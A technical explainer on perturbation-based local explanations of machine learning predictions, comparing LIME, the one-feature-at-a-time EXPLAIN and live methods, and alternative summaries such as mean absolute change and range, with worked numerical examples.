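# Perturbation-based local explanations in the style of LIME: how feature values are varied and how the effects are combined per feature

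## What is a perturbation-based local explanation?

A perturbation-based local explanation is a set of numbers, one for each feature of an input, that describes how much each feature mattered for a single prediction of a machine learning model. To obtain the numbers, a program makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and compares the outputs with the output on the original. The program uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

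LIME changes many features in the same copy. An older family of methods and live, a later variant of LIME, change only one feature per copy. People often describe the whole approach as "change a feature and see what happens", which fits the older family and live but not LIME itself.

### The model, the user and the terms

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the purpose of an explanation with a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache contribute to the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with their medical knowledge and then decide whether to rely on the prediction.

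The doctor cannot get this list by reading the model. The model may be too complicated, as with a neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees, or its owner may keep it closed. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, notes that users of commercial decision services have no access to the model's weights or its gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs). The doctor can still submit inputs and record outputs. Methods that need nothing more are called "model-agnostic" because they work in the same way on any model.

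The instance, written x, is the single input whose prediction is being explained, and f(x) is the model's output on it. For a classifier, f(x) is usually the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. A feature is one component of the input, such as a column of a table, a word or a patch of an image. A perturbed copy is x with one or more feature values replaced.

The features in an explanation can differ from those the model uses. A text classifier may represent words as long vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while the explanation uses only the presence or absence of words. For images, LIME groups neighboring pixels of similar color into patches called superpixels. Such features keep the explanation readable but limit what it can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The sepia tone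 covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label.

### Local and global explanations

This kind of explanation is local because it concerns one instance. A global explanation describes the model's behavior over a whole dataset, for example by ranking features according to how much the model relies on them. A local and a global explanation of the same model can differ and both be correct.

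In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, then examined its predictions on 4,512 others. In most compounds that contained an epoxide, a small ring with an oxygen atom in it, the epoxide raised the predicted probability of mutation. But in almost all the steroids with an epoxide, its local influence was just below zero, which agrees with an immunity that toxicologists had described in 1983. Someone who saw only the global trend would misjudge the epoxide's effect in these steroids. Baehrens and colleagues measured local influence with gradients rather than perturbed copies, but averages can hide such differences when influence is measured by perturbation as well.

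One can also combine local explanations into a global view. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, sums the explanations of many instances, keeping evidence for a class separate from evidence against it. Without that separation, a feature value that supports the class in some contexts and counts against it in others could appear to have no effect.

An explanation can be called "local" even if some of the perturbed copies are not close to x. A copy can hold a value from the far end of a feature's range, and LIME is designed to include copies that differ from x in most of their features, though it gives them less weight.

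### Explaining the model and explaining the world

These methods measure only the model's responses, so if the model is wrong about the world, a faithful explanation of it will be wrong about the world too.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME's explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was informative about the classifier because it exposed a fault that the accuracy figure had hidden, but it was not useful as an account of how atheists and Christians write.

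According to Robnik-Šikonja, whether an explanation is correct for a given model does not depend on whether the model's prediction is correct. He also found empirically that more accurate models tend to yield better explanations. The two claims are compatible because a more accurate model has picked up more of the real relations in the data, so a faithful explanation of the model also comes closer to those relations.

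These explanations also differ from causal claims. If a perturbed copy of a medical record has a lower cholesterol value, the model's response shows what the model does with a lower number in that column, not what would happen to the patient if a drug lowered their cholesterol. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard confusing the two as a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields.

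### Three choices in every method

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 local and global explanation methods and found that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which model behavior it examines, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

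When explaining one prediction, the behavior to examine is already settled. The designer still has to choose how many features to change in each copy, where the replacement values come from, and how to turn the model's responses into one number per feature. Covert and colleagues count the first choice as part of the summary, but it helps to treat it separately.

The computation needed depends largely on how many features change in each copy. If each copy changes one feature, and each feature has one fixed replacement value, an instance with d features needs only d + 1 queries, one for x itself and one for each copy. Seeing what the model does when features change together requires joint perturbation, the replacement of several features in the same copy. There are 2^d ways to choose which features keep their values, which is 16 for four features and more than a billion for thirty, so joint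 methods usually work from a random sample. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest from 5,000 sampled copies in under three seconds on a laptop, while a prediction of Inception, a neural network for images, took around ten minutes.

Most models cannot accept a blank, so to "remove" a feature, a program has to replace it with something or, in text, delete the word. It might gray out a patch of an image, or draw a new value from those the feature takes in the training data. It might also draw only values that are plausible given the instance's other features, which is harder because it requires modeling how the features depend on each other. The rule or distribution that supplies the new values is called the replacement distribution.

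This choice can change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, and the instance (1, 1), where the output is 1. They apply Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference point to the instance. If the reference point is (0, 0), each feature receives one half. If it is (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second feature changes along the line. Both results are correct for their respective reference points. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes an explanation should state the assumptions behind it.

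The last choice is how to calculate each feature's effect from the outputs. The simplest option is to subtract the output on the copies from the output on x. Another is to fit a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the complex model's outputs on the perturbed copies, and use its coefficients as the explanation. A third option, the Shapley value, averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

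| Method | Features changed per copy | Replacement values | How responses become a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (images) | One patch | A fixed value, such as zero | Difference from the original output |
| Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method of 2008 | One | Each possible value, weighted by its frequency | Difference between the original output and the weighted average |
| live | One, picked at random | A random draw from the feature's values in the data | Coefficient of a fitted surrogate model |
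| LIME (images) | Usually several | A default, such as gray | Coefficient of a weighted linear surrogate model |
| LIME (tables) | Usually several | Draws from a replacement distribution | Coefficient of a weighted linear surrogate model |

The row for live shows why the choices should be described separately. This method makes its copies the way the older family does and fits a regression as LIME does, so a description that mentions only the regression would make live and LIME look alike.

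### A short history

The idea of leaving out one piece of evidence at a time is older than LIME. Baehrens and colleagues trace it to work on expert systems, where Suermondt in 1992 measured how much a system's conclusion changed when one piece of evidence was missing. In 2007, Lemaire and Féraud varied a model's inputs one at a time for individual instances.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published their method for explaining single predictions in 2008. Retraining a model without a feature directly shows what it would predict without that feature, but the retraining must be repeated for every feature or set of features in question. According to Baehrens and colleagues, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed keeping the model and replacing the feature's value instead, using prior knowledge of how common each value is. Robnik-Šikonja later distributed the method under the name EXPLAIN, together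 with a companion method, IME, that considers subsets of features and estimates Shapley values.

LIME followed in 2016. The position paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) describes two existing ways to explain a black-box model: training a readable model on its predictions, or perturbing its inputs and seeing how its predictions change. The paper presents LIME as doing both.

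Two years later, Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages*, released live, an alternative implementation of LIME for regression problems in R. Its standard procedure duplicates the instance many times and, in each duplicate, replaces the value of one randomly chosen feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the original dataset. It then fits a simple model, most often a sparse linear one, to the outputs. Staniak and Biecek state that live explores the neighborhood of an instance differently from LIME, but because the two methods share a family name, readers can mistakenly believe that LIME also changes one feature at a time.

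LIME is still widely used. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, found 21,343 papers citing the original by January 2025, with applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. A guide for clinical researchers, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), uses a LIME-style analysis to explain the prediction for a single patient. Research on replacement values also continues, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explores photorealistic perturbations for images instead of the usual masked patches. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tests LIME with 200 perturbed copies per instance, far fewer than the 5,000 in the 2016 timing.

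Delaunay applied both designs to a new type of language model, on the market since September 2026, that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options and writes no text. He used a method that deletes one word at a time, as well as LIME and KernelSHAP, a regression method that estimates Shapley values. Because these models answer in a single pass, running 512 perturbed copies of an input took between 1.3 and 3.2 seconds.

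### A model small enough to check by hand

With real data, nobody knows for certain which features should get credit. A small artificial model avoids this problem. Robnik-Šikonja uses one with three relevant yes/no features and one irrelevant feature, and a similar model is convenient for comparing methods.

The model has four features, A1 to A4, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when A1 = 1 and A2 = A3, and 0 otherwise. A4 does not affect the output. All 16 possible inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent of each other. Four inputs give output 1: (1,0,0,0), (1,0,0,1), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1).

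The rule contains an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Whether A2 = 1 helps or hurts depends on A3, and neither A2 nor A3 matters when A1 = 0.

Two instances are useful test cases: (1,0,0,1), where both conditions hold and the output is 1, and (0,0,1,0), where both conditions fail and the output is 0. The natural replacement distribution gives 0 and 1 equal chances for every feature, so when a program replaces A2 in (1,0,0,1), half of the draws return the old value and produce copies identical to the instance.

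## How does an explainer that changes one feature at a time work?

For each feature, an explainer of this kind changes that feature's value in the instance, keeps the others fixed and records how much the model's output changes. EXPLAIN, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008, calculates a feature's single-swap effect by averaging the model's outputs over the feature's possible values and subtracting that average from f(x). The live package also makes copies of the instance with one feature changed in each, but it fits a regression to the outputs. The regression's coefficients are single-swap effects in another form.

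### Predicting without the feature

The 2008 method compares the model's prediction for the instance with what the model would predict if the value of feature i were unknown. Suppose a model gives a sneezing patient a 0.8 probability of flu and would give 0.5 without knowing whether the patient sneezes. The difference of 0.3 is the effect of the sneezing. A positive effect means the value supports the class, and a negative effect means it counts against the class.

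EXPLAIN approximates the second prediction. It runs the model once for each value the feature can take and averages the outputs, giving each value a weight equal to its share of the training data. Write f(x; i = v) for the output on a copy of x in which feature i has the value v, and p(v) for the share of v in the training data. The single-swap effect is then

effect of feature i = f(x) − Σᵥ p(v) · f(x; i = v).

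In the flu example, suppose a quarter of the patients in the training data sneeze, and the model gives this patient 0.8 with sneezing and 0.4 without. The average is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

When a numerical feature has too many values to try them all, Robnik-Šikonja divides its range into bins, uses the midpoint of each bin as the replacement value, and weights each output by the bin's share of the data. With bins of 0–20, 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80 years, a patient's copies would have the ages 10, 30, 50 and 70. This takes fewer queries, but the output at 50 is used for every age from 40 to 60. If the model's prediction changed sharply at 52, the change would appear to happen at 60, the edge of the bin. A patient aged 41 also gets a copy aged 50, so the patient's own bin can add to the effect.

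An explainer can avoid the bins by using every value that occurs in the data. In *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues (2021) start from this version of the method to explain the household income estimates that social institutions in Costa Rica use when they assess families. Their model predicts income per person, so each effect is an amount of money. Later versions of their algorithm, which also change features in pairs, take replacement values only from households below the poverty line. For the same model and household, an effect then gives a comparison with poor households instead of the whole population.

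ExplainPrediction, the R package that contains EXPLAIN, also offers a faster option, which is to make a single copy with the feature marked as missing. The result then depends on how the model handles missing entries. Some models fill the gap with the feature's most common value, so a patient who already has that value would get an effect of zero, even if other values would change the prediction. Other models treat the missing entry as information. If doctors order a test mainly when they suspect an illness, a record without a result looks like that of a healthier patient. Some models don't accept missing entries at all. Averaging over real values avoids these differences, so users can compare effects across models.

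The averaging takes one query for x and at most one more for each value of each feature, so thirty features with ten values or bins each need at most 301 queries.

### A worked example

The four-feature model introduced earlier outputs 1 when A1 = 1 and A2 = A3, and 0 otherwise. Its output on the instance (1,0,0,1) is 1. Both values of every feature are equally common, so each value has a weight of one half in the averages.

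| Feature replaced | Output when it is 0 | Output when it is 1 | Average | Single-swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The irrelevant feature gets 0 and the three relevant ones get equal credit. This seems right for this instance because changing any one of the three would break the rule.

The effects add up to 1.5, although the model's output cannot exceed 1. The average output over all 16 inputs is 0.25, so only a difference of 0.75 needs explaining. Single-swap effects overlap when several features are each necessary for the output, so they are not shares of the prediction.

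The effects also do not identify the model's rule, because quite different rules can produce the same explanation. Robnik-Šikonja works through a model that checks whether the number of ones among three features is odd or even. Changing any one of the three always reverses the answer, so the effects at his instance are again 0.5 for each of them and 0 for a fourth, irrelevant feature. If the output changes only when two features change together, changing one feature at a time gives every feature an effect of zero.

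### Three scales for the effect

EXPLAIN can express the effect on three scales. Below, p is the model's probability on the instance, and q is the weighted average that stands in for the prediction without the feature.

| Scale | Formula | Value for A1, A2 and A3 at (1,0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of probabilities | p − q | 0.5 |
| Information difference | log₂ p − log₂ q | 1 bit |
| Weight of evidence | log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(q / (1 − q)) | 4.09 |

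The weight of evidence compares odds, which are the probability that the class is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. On this scale, moving from 0.98 to 0.99 is a larger change than moving from 0.50 to 0.60, because it halves the chance of error.

A probability of 1 would make the odds infinite, so probabilities are usually adjusted with the Laplace correction, which moves them slightly away from 0 and 1. With two classes and N training examples, it replaces p with (pN + 1) / (N + 2). If the training data are the 16 possible inputs, a probability of 1 becomes 17/18, with odds of 17 to 1, while 0.5 stays at 0.5, with even odds. The weight of evidence is therefore log₂ 17, or 4.09.

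If the same model had learned its rule from 1,000 examples, the calculation would give log₂ 1001, or 9.97. In ExplainPrediction, N is the number of training rows by default. A very large weight of evidence for a confident prediction therefore partly reflects the size of the training set.

Within one explanation, p is the same for every feature, so all three scales put the features in the same order from most supportive to most opposed. But whether a supporting feature matters more than an opposing one can depend on the scale. For example, if p = 0.9 and two features have q = 0.8 and q = 0.98, the differences are 0.10 and −0.08, so the supporting feature looks slightly stronger. The weights of evidence are 1.17 and −2.44, so on that scale the opposing feature is about twice as strong.

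With two classes, explaining the other class changes only the sign of a difference or a weight of evidence. It also changes the size of an information difference, which for p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 is 0.17 bits for the class and −1 bit for its alternative. For regression models, which predict quantities, ExplainPrediction offers only the plain difference.

### The instance's own value shrinks the effect

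Changing A1 in (1,0,0,1) takes the output from 1 all the way to 0, yet the effect of A1 is only 0.5. The average includes the value the instance already has, and that value contributes no change, as Carrillo and colleagues also note for their algorithm. If p(own) is the share of the training data with the instance's value, then

effect of feature i = (1 − p(own)) × (f(x) − average output over the other values).

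The shrinkage can be severe. For the same model and instance, the effect of A1 would be 0.9 if 10% of the training data had A1 = 1, but only 0.1 if 90% did.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. A doctor learns little from a patient's normal temperature, because most patients have one, so a small effect is correct. But a user may want to know how much a different temperature would change the prediction. The effect is then too small, and dividing it by 1 − p(own) gives the average over actual changes. When two features have very different distributions, this correction can reverse which one ranks higher.

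### Other ways to combine the responses

The signed average can also mislead because increases and decreases cancel. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of a textbook on model explanation, uses a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. One passenger, Henry, is a 47-year-old man in first class with a predicted survival probability of 0.246. His probability would fall to 0.054 in second class, 0.100 in third class, 0.096 as engineering crew and 0.092 as restaurant staff, but rise to 0.454 as deck crew.

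With equal weights on these six values, the average output is 0.174 and the single-swap effect of class is 0.072. The effect is small for a feature that can nearly double Henry's chances or cut them by three quarters, because the one large increase cancels much of the four decreases.

#### Mean absolute change

Averaging the absolute changes keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. For Henry's class and the same six values, the mean absolute change is 0.142, about twice the signed effect. *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, a companion chapter, defines this measure as the expected value of |f(x; i = v) − f(x)| over the distribution of the feature. It gives two ways to estimate the measure, either counting each distinct value once or weighting values by how often they occur.

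The weights affect how the features rank for Henry. When each distinct value counts once, gender scores 0.337, the number of siblings and spouses aboard 0.169, age 0.167 and class 0.143. Weighting values by frequency makes the number of siblings and spouses less important relative to the other features. Like a large share of the passengers, Henry had none aboard, so most of the weight falls on his own value, which contributes zero.

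In general, the score does not show whether changing a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations* recommends showing the model's responses alongside it. For Henry's gender, the direction can be worked out. The score of 0.337 is a mean over two values, and his own value contributes zero, which implies that the prediction changes by 0.674 when he becomes a woman. It starts at 0.246 and cannot fall by that much, so it must rise to 0.920.

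#### Range

A third summary is the gap between the highest and lowest outputs. Främling (2023) argues in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* that "importance" should mean this gap. His method, Contextual Importance and Utility, dates from 1992, according to *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024). The method divides the gap by the full range of the model's output, which is 1 for a probability. For a numerical feature, the program tries the smallest and largest values and a set of random values between them. This finds the exact gap if the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases.

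Främling separates a feature's importance from how favorable its current value is. In a student's average grade, a course's importance is the number of credits it carries, and the student's grade in the course shows how favorable its value is. Both can be determined without comparing the student to others, whereas a single-swap effect measures the instance's value against what is typical.

The method therefore gives a second number, the position of f(x) between the lowest and highest outputs, where 0 is the lowest and 1 is the highest. For Henry's class, the importance is 0.454 − 0.054 = 0.400 and the position is 0.48, just below the middle. Multiplying the importance by the position minus 0.5 gives a signed influence of −0.008. The single-swap effect of the same feature was positive, at 0.072. The signs differ because Främling's influence compares f(x) with the midpoint of the lowest and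 highest outputs, while the single-swap effect compares it with the average.

Unlike the other two summaries, the range does not depend on the feature's current value. It also does not depend on how common each value is, so one rare value can determine it.

#### A case where the summaries disagree

Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 0.50 probability of approval. Three features each have five equally common values, and each list of outputs starts with the output for the applicant's own value.

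| Feature | Outputs for the five values | Single-swap effect | Mean absolute change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.50, 0.90, 0.10, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Debt | 0.50, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Guarantor | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Region ranks last by the size of the single-swap effect but first by both the mean absolute change and the range. Debt ranks above guarantor on the mean absolute change and below it on the range. An applicant who wants to know what worked in their favor would look at the single-swap effect and find that it was their level of debt. Someone using that measure to check whether the model treats regions differently would miss that it does.

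The size of the single-swap effect cannot exceed the mean absolute change, which cannot exceed the range. The first two are equal when all the changes go in the same direction. A yes/no feature has only one possible change, so the choice between those two measures affects only the sign. DrWhy's *Variable importance via oscillations* describes an R package, vivo, that computes eight variants of such measures, so a user who reports "importance" needs to state which one they used.

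#### The full response curve

All these numbers summarize one curve, the model's output as a function of a single feature with the others held at the instance's values. This is the ceteris paribus profile, from the Latin for "other things equal". To draw it, the textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* lays an even grid over the feature's range, makes a copy of the instance with each grid value, runs the model on the copies and plots the outputs, with a dot for the instance itself. For a categorical feature, the plot has a bar for each category. The software in *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* uses 101 grid points by default, so a full set of curves takes about 101 model queries for each numerical feature.

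The curve can show that a prediction rises and then falls as a feature changes, which a single number for that feature cannot. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* gives the example of a model that predicts the sex of penguins, applied to a penguin with a bill 20.6 millimeters deep. Making the bill shallower first raises the probability of "female" slightly and then lowers it greatly.

The slope of the curve at the instance also measures importance, and Biecek (2018), in *DALEX*, relates it to the local importance that LIME measures. The slope can differ greatly from a single-swap effect. In Biecek's example of apartment prices, small changes in the year of construction do not affect the prediction, so the slope at the instance is zero. If the curve jumps at a more distant year, the single-swap effect is still nonzero.

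Curves take more work to read, since a model with hundreds of features has hundreds of them. The mean absolute change can help readers choose which curves to look at first. When features are correlated, a curve can also be misleading far from the dot, because the copies there may combine values that cannot occur together. These curves are also commonly called "individual conditional expectation" curves. Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared 27 R packages and found only five that could draw them for a single instance.

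### From single instances to the whole model

One can describe a whole model by explaining many instances and averaging each feature's effects. Robnik-Šikonja averages positive and negative effects separately because they can cancel each other out, as the four-feature model shows.

A2 has no effect on the eight inputs where A1 = 0. When A1 = 1, its effect is 0.5 on the four inputs where A2 = A3 and −0.5 on the four where they differ. The average effect over all 16 inputs is zero, as if A2 were irrelevant. Averaging the positive and negative effects separately, each over all 16 inputs, gives 0.125 and −0.125.

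The single-swap effect is the model's output minus its average output over the feature's values. If the features are independent and the instances follow the same distribution as the replacement values, both terms average to the model's mean output across all instances, so the average effect is zero for every feature of every model. A global ranking by signed averages would therefore reflect only sampling error and correlation between features.

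Averaging a feature's effect separately for each of its values is informative. In the same model, the effect of A1 averages 0.25 over inputs with A1 = 1 and −0.25 over inputs with A1 = 0. Robnik-Šikonja's charts for another random forest on the Titanic data also show averages for each value. For one adult man in first class, whose predicted survival probability is 0.32, being male lowers the prediction, being in first class raises it, and being an adult hardly matters. The averages next to these effects show that first class helps other passengers more, on average, than it helps him. Over the whole model, sex has the strongest effect.

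Främling questions whether averaging is the right way to get a global measure, since a feature's effect depends on its value in each instance. His range avoids this problem for linear models, where it is the same at every instance. For other models, the range also varies between instances, and one still has to decide how to combine the ranges.

### The test of 2008

According to Robnik-Šikonja, the 2008 evaluation of the method showed that better models lead to better explanations. This finding reflects both the model and the method, because errors in either can make an explanation miss the true relations in the data.

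When an explanation doesn't match the true rule, the model could have learned the wrong rule, or the method could have misdescribed what the model learned. For example, a model that failed to learn the odd-or-even rule might output 0.5 for every input, and all its single-swap effects would then be zero. That explanation would describe the model accurately but be far from the correct one for the data. An explanation that matches the true rule is good evidence for both the model and the method. Robnik-Šikonja acknowledges that errors in a model's probabilities carry over into the explanations.

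### live

EXPLAIN goes through the values of each feature systematically, whereas live samples them. For each copy of the instance, live picks one feature uniformly at random and redraws its value from the data. The user chooses the number of copies, so the number of queries does not depend on the number of features, but when there are more features, each is changed in fewer copies on average. Staniak and Biecek call the right number of copies an open problem for both live and LIME.

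By default, the published version of live gives more weight to copies closer to the instance, using a bell-shaped Gaussian function of distance. In the preprint, Staniak and Biecek gave all copies equal weight and made sure the first copies covered every feature once. Results may therefore differ between versions of live.

Their example in the preprint is a model that predicts the quality of Portuguese red wines from 11 chemical properties. The model is a support vector machine, whose inner workings are hard to read directly. For the fifth wine in the data it predicts a quality of 5.03, and the actual rating is 5. live made 500 copies of this wine, or about 45 for each property, and the regression gave these coefficients, among others:

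| Property | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.23 | 0.21 to 0.26 |
| Sulphates | 1.19 | 1.08 to 1.30 |
| Volatile acidity | −1.47 | −1.64 to −1.29 |
| Residual sugar | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| Density | −27.45 | −41.49 to −13.41 |

Density has by far the largest coefficient because of its units. Each coefficient is the change in predicted quality when a property increases by 1. The wine's density is 0.9978, so an increase of 1 would roughly double it, while an increase of 0.001 lowers the predicted quality by about 0.03. Ranking live's raw coefficients by size is therefore a mistake when the features have different units.

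The coefficients also measure something different from single-swap effects, so a positive number in live's table doesn't necessarily mean that the feature's current value raised the prediction. Alcohol has a positive coefficient because the predicted quality rises as alcohol increases. Yet Staniak and Biecek report a Shapley value of −0.22 for this wine's alcohol, meaning that its content of 9.4% lowers the prediction compared with the average. The two results are consistent if 9.4% is low for these wines.

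### What live's regression computes

The link between live's coefficients and single-swap effects is exact if the surrogate model has to pass through the instance. Its intercept is then f(x), and for a copy z it has the form

g(z) = f(x) + Σᵢ βᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ).

Each copy differs from the instance in at most one feature, so at most one term of the sum is not zero. Consider a copy that changes feature i by an amount δ = zᵢ − xᵢ. Its squared error is (f(z) − f(x) − βᵢδ)², which contains no coefficient except βᵢ. The regression therefore falls apart into separate problems, one for each feature. With equal weights on the copies, the best coefficient is

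βᵢ = Σ δ (f(z) − f(x)) / Σ δ² = Σ δ² [(f(z) − f(x)) / δ] / Σ δ²,

where the sums run over the copies that changed feature i. The expression in square brackets is the change in output divided by the change in the feature, or the effect of one swap per unit. The coefficient is an average of these per-unit effects, and each has a weight equal to the squared size of the change.

Weighting by δ² gives more distant copies more influence, even though the method aims to be local. Suppose one copy raises a feature by 1 and the output by 1, and another raises the feature by 10 and the output by 2. The per-unit effects are 1 and 0.2, and their plain average is 0.6. The regression gives the second copy 100 times the weight of the first, so the coefficient is 21/101, or about 0.21, close to the second copy's effect. The Gaussian weights in the published version counteract this by multiplying each δ² by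 a number that falls with distance.

When a yes/no feature changes, δ is 1 or −1, and the coefficient is the change in output when the feature switches from 0 to 1. At (1,0,0,1), live gives 1 for A1, −1 for A2, −1 for A3 and 0 for A4, while EXPLAIN gave 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The nonzero coefficients from live are twice the size of EXPLAIN's because copies in which the draw returned the old value have δ = 0 and drop out of the formula, so they don't shrink the result. A2 and A3 get negative coefficients because they are 0 in this instance, and raising either one to 1 breaks the rule.

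An ordinary regression also estimates the intercept. With yes/no features this makes no difference, as long as at least one copy is identical to the instance and every feature changes in some copy, because the regression can then fit all the outputs exactly. With numerical features and a curved response, the estimated intercept, a, can differ from f(x). With equal weights, each coefficient then shifts by (f(x) − a) × Σδ / Σδ². The shift is zero if the draws lie evenly around the instance's value and grows if most of them lie on one side, as happens when the instance's value is unusually high or low. A curved response to one feature can therefore change the coefficient of another.

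Staniak and Biecek also allow surrogates other than linear models, and suggest decision trees because they can help to discover interactions. However, live's standard sampling changes at most one feature in each copy, so a tree fitted to these copies cannot detect interactions in the model being explained. The published version of live has other sampling options, including draws from a multivariate normal distribution, that change several features at once, so a tree can detect interactions.

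## How does LIME choose its perturbed copies?

LIME draws its perturbed copies at random. For images, it hides a random selection of patches. For tables, by default it redraws every value in every copy, so with ten numerical features a typical copy has seven or eight of them in a different bin from the instance. The default weights for tables favor nearby copies only slightly. A copy with every feature in a different bin still counts 41% as much as the instance.

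### The general recipe

The recipe that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016 has five steps:

1. Divide the instance into features that a reader can understand, such as the patches of an image.
2. Choose a random set of these features to keep. The size of the set is also random.
3. Build a copy that keeps the chosen features and replaces the rest, then run the model on it.
4. Give the copy a weight according to how similar it is to the instance.
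5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then fit a linear surrogate model that uses only a few of the features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Each copy has a list of keep indicators, one per feature, set to 1 if the copy keeps the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a photograph has 50 patches. A copy that keeps 12 and grays out the other 38 has 12 ones and 38 zeros, while the original photograph has 50 ones. The model receives the partly gray picture, but the surrogate model receives only the ones and zeros, so it can be simple even when the model works on millions of pixel values.

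Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph containing an acoustic guitar, which the Inception network had classified as an electric one. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments.

### The objective

The 2016 paper states the goal of the fit as a minimization. The explanation of x is the surrogate model g, out of a set G of candidates, that minimizes

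L(f, g, π) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g reproduces the outputs of the model f near x, and π is the weighting that defines "near". Ω measures how complicated g is. G could contain decision trees, with their depth as Ω, but Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, with the number of nonzero coefficients as Ω.

For L they use a weighted squared loss:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

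The sum runs over all the copies. In the formula, z is a copy, z′ is its list of keep indicators, D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. If the surrogate model's prediction for a copy is off by 0.1, that adds 0.008 to the loss when the copy's weight is 0.8 and 0.004 when it is 0.4. The fit can therefore have larger errors on distant copies for the same loss.

Ω is zero if the surrogate model has at most K nonzero coefficients and infinite if it has more, so K is a strict limit on the length of the explanation. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every possible set, about ten billion of them with 50 patches and K = 10. Ribeiro and colleagues approximate this search with the Lasso, a regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty falls, more features enter the model. LIME uses the resulting sequence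 of models to pick K features, then refits their coefficients by weighted least squares without the penalty.

This objective does not determine which copies to make. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the weights make the method fairly robust to noise in the sampling. How local an explanation is therefore depends on where the copies fall and how quickly the weights decline. The public lime package sets both differently for images than for tables.

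### Copies of an image

The 2016 method draws the number of patches to keep uniformly at random, while the package in effect tosses a coin for each patch. With 50 patches, nearly all of the package's copies keep about half. The 2016 method would gray out exactly one patch in about 2% of copies, compared with about 4 in 100 trillion with coin tosses. By default, the package also fills a hidden patch with its own average color instead of gray, so hiding a patch of plain sky changes very little.

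The weights matter more for images than for tables. According to the LIME documentation, the image explainer makes 1,000 copies and uses a kernel width of 0.25 with the cosine distance. For keep indicators, this distance is 1 minus the square root of the share of patches kept. A copy that keeps half its patches has a weight of 0.50. In an image with 50 patches, a copy with one hidden patch would have a weight of 0.999, and a copy with all of them hidden would have a weight of 0.0003. But copies at these extremes hardly ever occur. About 97% of the copies keep between 18 and 32 patches, and their weights lie between 0.28 and 0.73.

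### Copies of a table row

A table row has no obvious equivalent of a gray patch, so the program needs replacement values. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes how the package obtains them by default. Besides access to the model, the package needs a table of data, or at least summary statistics. People usually supply the training data, but other data can be used.

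#### Cutting features into bins

The package first cuts each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles, the values that divide the data into four equal groups. If a hospital's patients are between 18 and 90 years old and the quartiles of their ages are 30, 45 and 60, the bins are 18–30, 30–45, 45–60 and 60–90. Bins make the explanation easier to read because it can give a weight to "age between 30 and 45". A user can instead choose ten bins, or bins based on how well they separate the classes.

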